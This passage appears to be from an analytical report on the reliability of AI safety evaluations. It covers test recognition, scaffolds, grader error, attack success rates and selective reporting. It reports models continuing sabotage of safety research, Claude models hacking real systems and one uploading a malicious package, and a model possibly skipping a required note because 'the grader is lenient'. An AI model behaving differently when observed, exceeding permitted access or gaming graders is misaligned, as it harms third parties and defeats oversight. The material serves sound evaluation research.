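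In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best. They also found that the method can distort comparisons, since questions chosen to suit one model understated another's ability by up to 8 points. All the models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of real transcripts can change the ranking. A safety report that gives a recognition rate should therefore describe the real conversations it used.

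### What recognition does to a measured rate

Suppose a model recognises a share r of test runs. If it misbehaves at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the others, the measured rate is:

ra + (1 − r)b

If real use seldom looks like a test, the rate that matters is b, the rate of misbehaviour in runs the model doesn't recognise as tests. In one of its tests of Opus 5, the UK institute started the model partway through a transcript in which an AI agent was already sabotaging safety research. The model continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs, or 0.13%. If it never did so in runs it recognised as tests, b depends on how many runs it recognised. If it recognised only the 2.8% in which it mentioned a test, b would be 0.14%. If it recognised 95%, b would be 2 in 74, or 2.7%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.3% to 9.4%.

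The second figure is a pessimistic scenario, not an estimate, because the 95% accuracy comes from asking the model to compare pairs of transcripts from a different test. Results for other models also suggest that recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Mythos 5 chose correctly in 88% of pairs but continued the sabotage in 13.6% of runs. The institute said it could not be confident that Opus 5's good performance represented its behaviour in real use.

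A company with access to a model's internals can test directly how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and checking whether the behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a positive control for this method. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted in the test as it did with real users. The method can therefore work on a model with a deliberately trained fault, but it is less certain whether it would expose a fault that arose by accident.

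### What silence shows

A model that never mentions being in a test may still have recognised it. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without a written reasoning stage mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but do not obviously behave as though they were unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that all of them distinguished tests from real use internally, in at least some layers. Anthropic described Mythos 5's recognition of tests as significant and "not always verbalized".

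Mentions of being tested also rise and fall for reasons that nobody fully understands. Anthropic found significantly more in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. In the next model, Opus 5, they fell below the level of earlier models, although Opus 5 was better at identifying tests when asked.

In one case, an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules charged for the same receipt. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but it left out the note. At that point, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", though nobody had mentioned a grader. Such tools sometimes invent things, so this only hints at what written reasoning can leave out.

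*A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is still some evidence against an elaborate plan to deceive the testers, since the model would probably need to write out part of such a plan, but it isn't evidence that the model believed the situation was real. According to the same paper, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

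### When models took the real internet for a test

In 2026, some models behaved worse because they apparently mistook real use for a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better in tests. Anthropic analysed four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and it broke into real systems. These incidents are separate from one at the UK institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

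Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after searching 141,006 test runs. Those three involved six runs, but the search covered every run that could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, so 6 in 141,006 is not a rate of misbehaviour. That search missed some transcripts, including the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and nothing else as serious. By the rule for positive controls, finding four out of four supports 95% confidence only that the later search would catch at least 47% of such incidents.

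In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had labelled about 1% as real and 72% as simulated, and did not address the question for the rest. A model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked may therefore be a poor guide to what it concludes in the middle of a long task.

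The model's conclusion about whether the system was real may not have mattered much either. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added evidence that the system was real. The model then acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

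In another case, an unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into a stranger's system. When Anthropic replayed that deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission. A test that measured only whether a model can recognise a simulation would have missed that problem.

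Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. If each model had 150 independent runs, the margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so the newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5 but can't be told apart from each other. The rates are much harder to interpret, because in every harmful run the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. The rate in real use depends on how often a model would wrongly say this about a real situation, which a simulation can't measure. The automated investigator also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

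Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. There was a small warning, however, when Anthropic ran alignment tests on two versions of Mythos 5. The version trained without certain exercises on respecting boundaries did slightly worse. The difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so it was inconclusive, but Anthropic treated it as no difference and released that version because staff found it more useful. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

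### Predicted rates and rates in use

The most direct way to find out whether tests represent real use is to predict a rate before release and measure it afterwards. Williams and colleagues came close for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. Because their simulation replays real conversations, it gives few signs of being a test. On all three measures of recognition in the table, GPT-5.2's rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

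Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and behaviour. A forecast of no change might also correlate strongly with the observed rates, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that forecast for 11 of 20 behaviours. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the forecast for 8 of 11. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 11% of the time. This second comparison also favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of these behaviours.

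The 21-fold error on calculator hacking shows that conversations can seem real to the model and still give the wrong rate. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own earlier conversations, they could separate errors caused by the simulated environment from errors caused by changes in what users ask. Without the errors from the simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

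The main method regenerates only the next response, so it could not have reproduced the cybersecurity incidents, in which models worked for 10 to 34 hours. For longer tasks, the researchers used another model to imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the imitation against that judge, so a different model might still notice the difference.

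## How results change with the prompt, the tools and the grader

The same model can score differently on the same questions if the prompt, answer format, tools, computing budget or grader changes. A confidence interval calculated under one setup does not give a range for the score under another.

The measured effect of a prompt can depend heavily on the grader. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had four models answer clinical questions with a standard prompt and with one that told them to check whether they had enough evidence. When a small OpenAI model graded the answers, the second prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 21.8 to 27.7. The reduction was 13.1 points, far below that interval, when an Anthropic model graded the same answers.

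### Two cases on one virology test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. In its safety report for o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI used a format with a single correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that o3 scored 44% in that format and o1 scored 35%. o3's score was therefore about a quarter higher than o1's in the harder format, but no higher in the one OpenAI used.

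Sampling error probably doesn't explain why the scores were equal in one format and 9 points apart in the other. If the test had 300 questions, two separate scores of 59% would give an interval for the difference from −8 to 8 points, which excludes the 9-point gap. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. That would be odd at 59%, unless many of the remaining questions were faulty or too hard for any model. The questions also differed slightly between the formats, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test.

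The second case comes from Anthropic's safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company had updated its implementation of the test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. The update reversed the order of two earlier models:

| Model | Old implementation | New implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

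Anthropic judged that the new implementation "maintains parity" with the old one. This is fair for the overall level, since the average for the two earlier models hardly changed, but the gap between them changed by 7 points. Whether chance could explain that change depends on the number of runs. With 300 questions, one run of each and ρ = 0.5, the change would have a standard error of 4 points, so 7 points would not be remarkable. With five runs of each question, the standard error would be 1.8 points, and the new implementation would almost certainly have affected the two models differently.

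Anthropic doesn't consider these deviations meaningful for the models' ability to help with known weapons. Its conclusion holds either way, because every score is more than twice the experts' average of 0.221 and the company already treats these models as having that ability. But the deviations can change how models compare, since Mythos 5.1 scores slightly below Opus 5's old score and slightly above its new one.

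### Safety Under Scaffolding

The largest recent experiment on this problem tested scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it sees and does. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same 2,617 items in four setups and analysed 60,112 responses. (Most of the missing responses came from a batch answered by the wrong version of Gemini.) The items came from tests of social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusal and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's stated opinion.

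In the direct setup, the model simply answered the question. In the second, called ReAct, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. The third added a critic, another copy of the model that reviewed the first answer. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each separately and combined the results.

| Share of responses scored as safe | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
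|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tests | 75.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 68.6% |
| Truthfulness | 83.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 64.2% |
| Sycophancy, five models | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |
| Sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Gringras set a 2-point equivalence margin in advance, and the overall effects of ReAct and the critic fell within it. Map-reduce lowered the overall rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Its average effect on sycophancy was close to zero only because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better, so a company that relied on the average would have badly misjudged either model.

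Part of the map-reduce effect came from the multiple-choice format of three of the four tests. When the model split up a question, the answer options rarely reached the copies that worked on the parts. When Gringras put the options back for 200 items, four models regained between 40% and 91% of their lost score, and Llama 4 regained none. A company that uses map-reduce would still see the lower scores, but they don't necessarily mean that its model has worse values.

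Gringras also gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of responses without sycophancy rose from 33.7% in the multiple-choice form to 53.3% in the open-ended form, and the share without bias rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice form, with 57.1% of its responses free of sycophancy, but in the open-ended form Opus 4.6 scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model graded the open-ended ones, so the effect of the question format can't be separated from the effect of the grader.

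The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of test explained 15.1%. A scaffold can have a large effect even when the first figure is this small, so the figure would not support a developer's claim that scaffolds hardly matter. In the table's first row, three setups have safe rates of about 75% and the fourth has 68.6%. With these rates, the choice of setup explains about 0.4% of the variation, because nearly all of it is between individual answers, even though the fourth setup produces an extra unsafe answer in every 14.

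The study has limits. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when that model was excluded. The tests also cover fairly mild faults, and the results may not carry over to dangerous abilities or deliberate deception.

### Setups that hide what a model can do

The most worrying error for a rule-out claim is under-elicitation, in which the setup keeps a model from showing its full ability. Refusals are one cause. If a model refuses a tenth of the dangerous tasks and each refusal counts as a failure, its score will be a tenth too low.

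Companies use helpful-only versions to keep refusals from lowering test scores. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's results on its automated tests for known biological weapons, so it took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only version, which still refused occasionally, as in the expert sessions. Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the same safety report that all the evaluations used the final snapshot, so an auditor should ask which version produced each score.

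A few refusals can push a score below a nearby cut-off. On one long virology task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. If another 2% of runs had ended in refusal, the score would have been about 0.79.

A small computing budget is another cause, and it has become more important as models have learned to work for longer. Testers usually measure the budget in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models far more tokens than usual on five tests:

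| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

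The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from a budget 600 times as large. But on 71 hacking tasks, the ten models examined were all still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In another study, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

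If the score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound on the model's ability. A rule-out claim needs an upper bound. McFadyen and colleagues provide a simple check, which is to compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

gain per tenfold budget = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with 10 million tokens and 38% with 20 million. Doubling the tokens adds 8 points, which is equivalent to about 27 points for each tenfold increase (8/log₁₀ 2). If the trend continued, the model would solve 65% with 200 million tokens. The gains might level off before then, but the company would need to show that they do, or argue that attackers couldn't afford the larger budget.

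A new model may also look no better than its predecessor at a small budget but be much better at a large one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept gaining. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against budget and comparing models at matched budgets. The lower end of the curve also indicates what someone with little money could do.

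A generous setup can also overstate what a model would achieve in practice. In this study, models could submit up to 999 answers and, in one condition, were told whether each was right. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The right setup depends on the threat, because a hacker can often see whether an attack worked, while someone planning laboratory work may have to wait weeks to find out.

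Weak tools and technical limits can have the same effect as a small budget. A time limit can make a curve look flat when the model would have kept improving. In Gringras's experiment, a configuration error limited every setup to 1,024 output tokens, half the planned limit for the scaffolded setups. Of the 625 empty responses, 519 had hit this limit. The software also failed to read 3.0% of Gemini's multiple-choice answers through one online service, compared with 0.6% through two others.

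### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

In large tests, the grader that decides whether each response counts as a failure is usually another model. A grader's sensitivity is the share of true failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses it passes.

If the true failure rate is r, the grader will on average report:

observed rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

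Solving for r gives a correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

r = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 99% specificity and 70% sensitivity flags 2% of responses. The estimated true failure rate is 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%. The observed rate is too high even though the grader misses 30% of failures, because acceptable responses are so common that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about half of all flags. With this grader, the observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 3.2%, and too low above that.

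The estimate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. It would be 0.7% if the specificity were 98.5%, and 2.2% if it were 99.5%. So the company needs to know the specificity very accurately, which takes many human-labeled responses. Suppose the 2% comes from 10,000 responses. The usual interval, which ignores grader error, runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes the uncertainty about the grader. If people had checked the grader on 50 failures and 200 acceptable responses, the formula's interval for the true rate would run from 0% to 3.2%. With 10,000 acceptable responses instead of 200, it would run from 1.0% to 2.1%.

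People can find the false alarms by reading the 200 flagged responses. The missed failures are harder to find. In this example, about 43 of the 9,800 responses that the grader passed would be failures, so a random sample of 500 of these responses would contain only about two.

The correction also affects how to interpret a result with no flagged responses. A grader with 99% specificity would mistakenly flag about ten of 1,000 harmless responses. If a grader flags none, its specificity on those responses must be higher than 99%, but the result doesn't measure its sensitivity, so a positive control should test the grader too.

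### How well model graders perform on safety tests

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models to a known attack. By human judgement, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on one model and 5.0% on the other. The graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The study gives the errors of four graders, from which it is possible to work out what each would report for the two models together:

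| Grader | Successes caught (of 48) | Failed attacks wrongly flagged (of 992) | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 0 | 4.6% |
| Matching of words and phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successes, but its overall success rate was still within about a point of the correct one because its false alarms roughly offset the misses. A company that checked only the overall rate would have considered the tool a reasonable grader. On a different mix of responses, the two kinds of error would no longer cancel out.

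The cut-off for counting a response as a success can matter as much as the grader. When one model rated the responses from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Papers use both cut-offs, so a safety report that gives an attack success rate should also give the cut-off.

All eight graders rejected 918 of the responses and accepted ten, so they disagreed only on the remaining 112. Running several graders and sending people the cases where they differ therefore seems an efficient use of human labour. This approach would have found 39 of the 48 successes, but it can't reveal a failure that every grader misses.

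Model graders are less accurate when an attack produces strange text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested them against 6,442 human-verified labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance and substantially overestimated how often attacks succeeded. Some attacks that appear powerful may therefore only be good at fooling the grader. At that level of accuracy, correcting the observed success rate for grader error is nearly useless. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 50%, that is 0.05, so an error of 1 point in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate.

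In the comparison of eight graders, a model given explicit criteria agreed fairly well with people (κ = 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Gringras found that two model graders from different companies agreed on 94.7% of the responses compared. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both models may make the same mistakes. In the same study, one of DeepSeek's safety measures rose by 3.6 points under the main model grader but fell by 14.2 under a cruder grader that looked for words typical of refusals.

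A grader's error rates on one set of responses also can't be assumed to hold for another. In Afrasyab's study, three clinicians reviewed selected answers without knowing how the models had graded them. Against their judgments, the main grader had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 55%. At those rates, it should flag at least 45% of any set of answers. It flagged only 24.7% of the full set with the cautious prompt, so correcting for grader error would give a negative rate. Its specificity on those answers must have been at least 75%, so the reviewed answers were probably harder to judge than the rest. Afrasyab sensibly treats the grader's results as evidence of the direction of the change, but not its exact size.

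### When attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two such rates makes sense only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

The first condition fails when attackers get different numbers of attempts. In one published comparison, a new method got 392 answers per request, of which the best was kept, while an older method got only one. The new method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. With 392 independent answers, even a 1% chance of success per answer becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

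Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They sent Llama 2 each of a set of ordinary requests 50 times, using settings that made its answers vary a lot. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader, so it may have added little to plain repetition.

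The requests also have to be comparable and harmful. One public set includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests is not evidence that a model is dangerous, and refusing them all may make a model less useful without making it safer.

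The second condition can fail even with the same requests, attempts and grader. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the grader classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. Its sensitivity is 76% and its specificity 84% on the first model, compared with 90% and 70% on the second. The measured success rates will be 46% and 60%, although the models are equally safe. As a real example, Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that graders often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm.

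A grader with the same error rates on both models shrinks the difference between them but does not create one. With 99% specificity and 70% sensitivity, true rates of 4% and 2% appear as 3.8% and 2.4%. An auditor should therefore ask for the grader's error rates on each model separately, particularly when the new model writes in a different style.

A comparison can be fair even when the setups differ in some ways. If the claim is that one company's product is safer than another's, each product should be tested with the system prompt and safeguards it has in use, because they are part of what is being compared. The attackers' requests, resources and number of attempts should be the same for both, and so should the standard for success. Rates from two companies' safety reports will seldom meet these conditions unless an outsider has tested both products.

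### Testing a sample of setups

Developers can reply that no report could cover every setup, since just five prompts, four sets of tools, three budgets and two graders make 120 combinations. Gringras's results partly support this reply, because two of the three scaffolds made little difference overall. But when Gringras looked at each test separately, only four of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and the direct setup met the 2-point margin.

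A company can test a random sample of the 120 combinations instead of all of them, just as it samples questions. This doesn't have to take more runs. Suppose a model's failure rate averages 4% across the setups in which people will use it, with a standard deviation of 2 points between setups. If the company runs 1,000 independent items in one randomly chosen setup, its estimate of the average has a standard error of 2.1 points, nearly all of it from the choice of setup. If it runs 100 items in each of ten randomly chosen setups, the standard error is 0.9 points. It can also report how much the rate varies between setups, which it can't estimate from just one.

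The average is the right summary for ordinary users, who are spread across many setups. Attackers can look for the weakest setup, so for misuse the company should also report the worst result. If ten setups all had a true failure rate of 4% and each was run 100 times, the worst would typically show about 7% by chance alone. The company should therefore rerun the worst setups from the first round on fresh items. For a dangerous ability, it should do the same with the highest-scoring setups.

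Choices made after the test are easier to vary because they need no new runs. Gringras repeated the main analysis in 18 ways, for example by leaving out one model or test, or by changing how unreadable answers counted. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe response in all 18, multiplying them by between 0.51 and 0.73. It also lowered them in 249 of a broader set of 256 analyses. Readers can use a table of such results to see whether a finding depends on one convenient choice, and which choices matter. For example, Opus 4.6's loss under map-reduce on the multiple-choice tests was 14.7 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and 10.7 if they were left out.

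Sampling only a few conditions leaves a lot of uncertainty about how much results vary. Gringras estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would reflect lasting differences between models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the data covered only six models and four tests, the estimate of 0.25 had a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be almost worthless or quite good. A company that publishes such a score for its own model would need results from many more conditions to show that the score means anything beyond the conditions tested.

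## What is left out of the report

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the research group METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. The company's index of the model's general ability used 46. No safety report could discuss every result, so companies have to choose which to include, and their choices can mislead readers even when every published number is correct.

A company chooses which test results to publish and which model snapshot or run supplies each score. After seeing the runs, it may choose how to summarise them, such as by reporting a median instead of a mean. It may also publish a score but omit details that readers need, such as the number of items. All of this happens in honest work, because space and time are short or because a test turns out to be faulty. Concealment means withholding a result because it would change readers' conclusions. Outsiders can rarely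 tell the difference from the published text, but the bias in the numbers depends on whether the result influenced the choice, whatever the motive.

### Forty comparisons with no real difference

Suppose a company compares a new model with its predecessor on 40 independent tests, and the two are equally safe on all of them. Each comparison has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement, so the chance of at least one such "improvement" is 1 − 0.975^40, or 64%. A company that mentioned only its significant improvements would therefore usually have at least one to report, even if the new model were no safer.

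The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 40 must reach the 0.125% level. This suits claims of improvement, but it makes real declines easier to miss. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a particular decline at the usual level would have only about a one-in-three chance at the stricter one. It is better to rerun every test that looks worse, using fresh items. If nothing has changed, about one of the 40 tests will look significantly worse the first time, and it has only a 2.5% chance of doing so again. Bonferroni's correction also depends on how many comparisons the company made, which may be many more than it published.

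Readers can sometimes check whether a finding holds despite what a report leaves out. Anthropic tests responses to harmful requests in 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time (± 0.73), compared with 96.34% (± 0.16) for Claude Opus 5. The company traces most of the 1.7-point gap to one area, illegal substances. If the areas have similar numbers of prompts, Fable 5.1's rate there must be more than 13 points lower, because a sixteenth of the prompts accounts for over half of the gap. If ± 0.73 is a 95% margin, that difference is roughly five standard errors, far too large to be the worst of 16 chance results. If ± 0.73 is one standard error, the difference is only about 2.6 standard errors, and the worst of 16 areas would show one that large by chance about 7% of the time.

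The choice of tests also affects combined scores. Anthropic's index put Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. The company got the interval by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread produced by leaving out a fifth of the tests is only about half of the true sampling error, so the interval is probably too narrow unless the company adjusted for this. The interval also doesn't account for any bias from systematically favouring certain kinds of test. In April, Anthropic called benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty about the index.

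### The best of several snapshots

If five snapshots have the same true score, the highest of their measured scores will on average be 1.16 standard errors above it. With a standard error of 2 points, reporting only the highest score adds about 2.3 points for five snapshots and 3.1 for ten.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which scores to make public. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high. Scoring the chosen version again on fresh votes would remove this bias.

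For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological weapons on several snapshots and reported the highest score on each test. This is cautious for a rule-out claim, because it errs toward making the model look more dangerous. On the first of two long virology tasks, the best snapshot scored 0.81, so a typical snapshot may have scored below the company's cut-off of 0.80.

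Choosing the best result has the opposite effect when the claim is about good behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and the company tests it 100 times, there is a 37% chance that it sees no misbehaviour. If the company tests five snapshots this way, each with the same 1% rate, the chance that at least one gets a clean result is 90%. The company may reasonably release the snapshot that did best, but it should test that snapshot again before reporting its failure rate.

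Selection can also distort comparisons between models. On the second virology task, Mythos Preview scored 0.94 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.87. If Mythos Preview's score was the best of five snapshots and Mythos 5.1's came from one, selection would account for about 1.2 standard errors of the gap. An auditor should ask for the score of every snapshot.

The highest reported score may understate what a model can do, because testers may never have seen the strongest version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some people compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and found them close in hacking ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at developing exploits. Some of Anthropic's external testers also had an early snapshot, and the company describes their results as a lower bound.

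The choice of run can matter as much as the choice of snapshot. In one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, the model has to speed up a program. Claude Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the standard tools and 427 times faster with experimental ones. Anthropic equates a speed-up of 200 times with eight hours of human work and 300 times with 40 hours, so the model missed both thresholds with the standard tools and passed both with the experimental ones. Mythos Preview achieved 399 times with the standard tools, about twice Opus 4.6's result with the same tools but slightly below its result with the experimental ones. Readers can see how much the choice of run affects the comparison because Anthropic published both figures for Opus 4.6.

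Reports should give the number of attempts alongside any extreme result. On a biological prediction task, one of Mythos 5.1's eight runs beat the best of 57 human participants. If the model's runs and the human results came from the same distribution, one of the model's runs would be the best of the 65 about 12% of the time (8/65). The model's average over all eight runs is stronger evidence, and Anthropic uses that average for comparison with its benchmarks.

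### Measures and checks chosen afterwards

On the same task, Anthropic changed which measures it reports. It originally scored models on their predictions for all the sequences and on the best sequence they designed. It later found that predictions for the top 5% of sequences, and the median designed sequence, distinguished recent models better. Choosing measures because they show differences tends to exaggerate those differences. Anthropic reduced this problem by also publishing the old measures and still basing its cut-offs on them.

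Anthropic handled another cut-off less well. An automated test checks whether a model can get past several methods that suppliers use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, across ten pathogens. In April, the cut-off for high concern was getting past every method for at least one pathogen. By September, it was getting past every method for all ten. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen. That is far short of the September cut-off, but whether it met the April one depends on how many methods it got past. Where Anthropic sets out the September rule, it mentions an update to a different test but not this change. It plans to drop the test because the scoring can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. Those flaws are a good reason to distrust the result, but they do not explain why Anthropic made the cut-off stricter.

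Checking some results more carefully than others can also create a bias. In April, Anthropic asked 18 staff members whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance of qualifying after three months of work on its tools. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the staff, as had happened with an earlier model, but this time it did not discuss them. Suppose a quarter of all answers, worrying or reassuring, would change after discussion. If the company discussed only the four worrying answers, three would remain. If it discussed all 18, the number of worrying answers would rise to between six and seven.

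When staff reported that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions, Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was smaller than it had first seemed, or different. The company acknowledged that looking only at positive claims introduced some selection bias, because nobody searched for contributions that staff had overlooked.

A company may also reconsider what a test means after seeing the score. In a simulated influence campaign, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. Anthropic associates scores in this range with its higher tier of manipulation risk. It called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the maximum and the targets were simulated users, not people. Both reasons are reasonable, but the second already applied before the test began. Anthropic could have stated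 in advance that even a high score could never settle the question.

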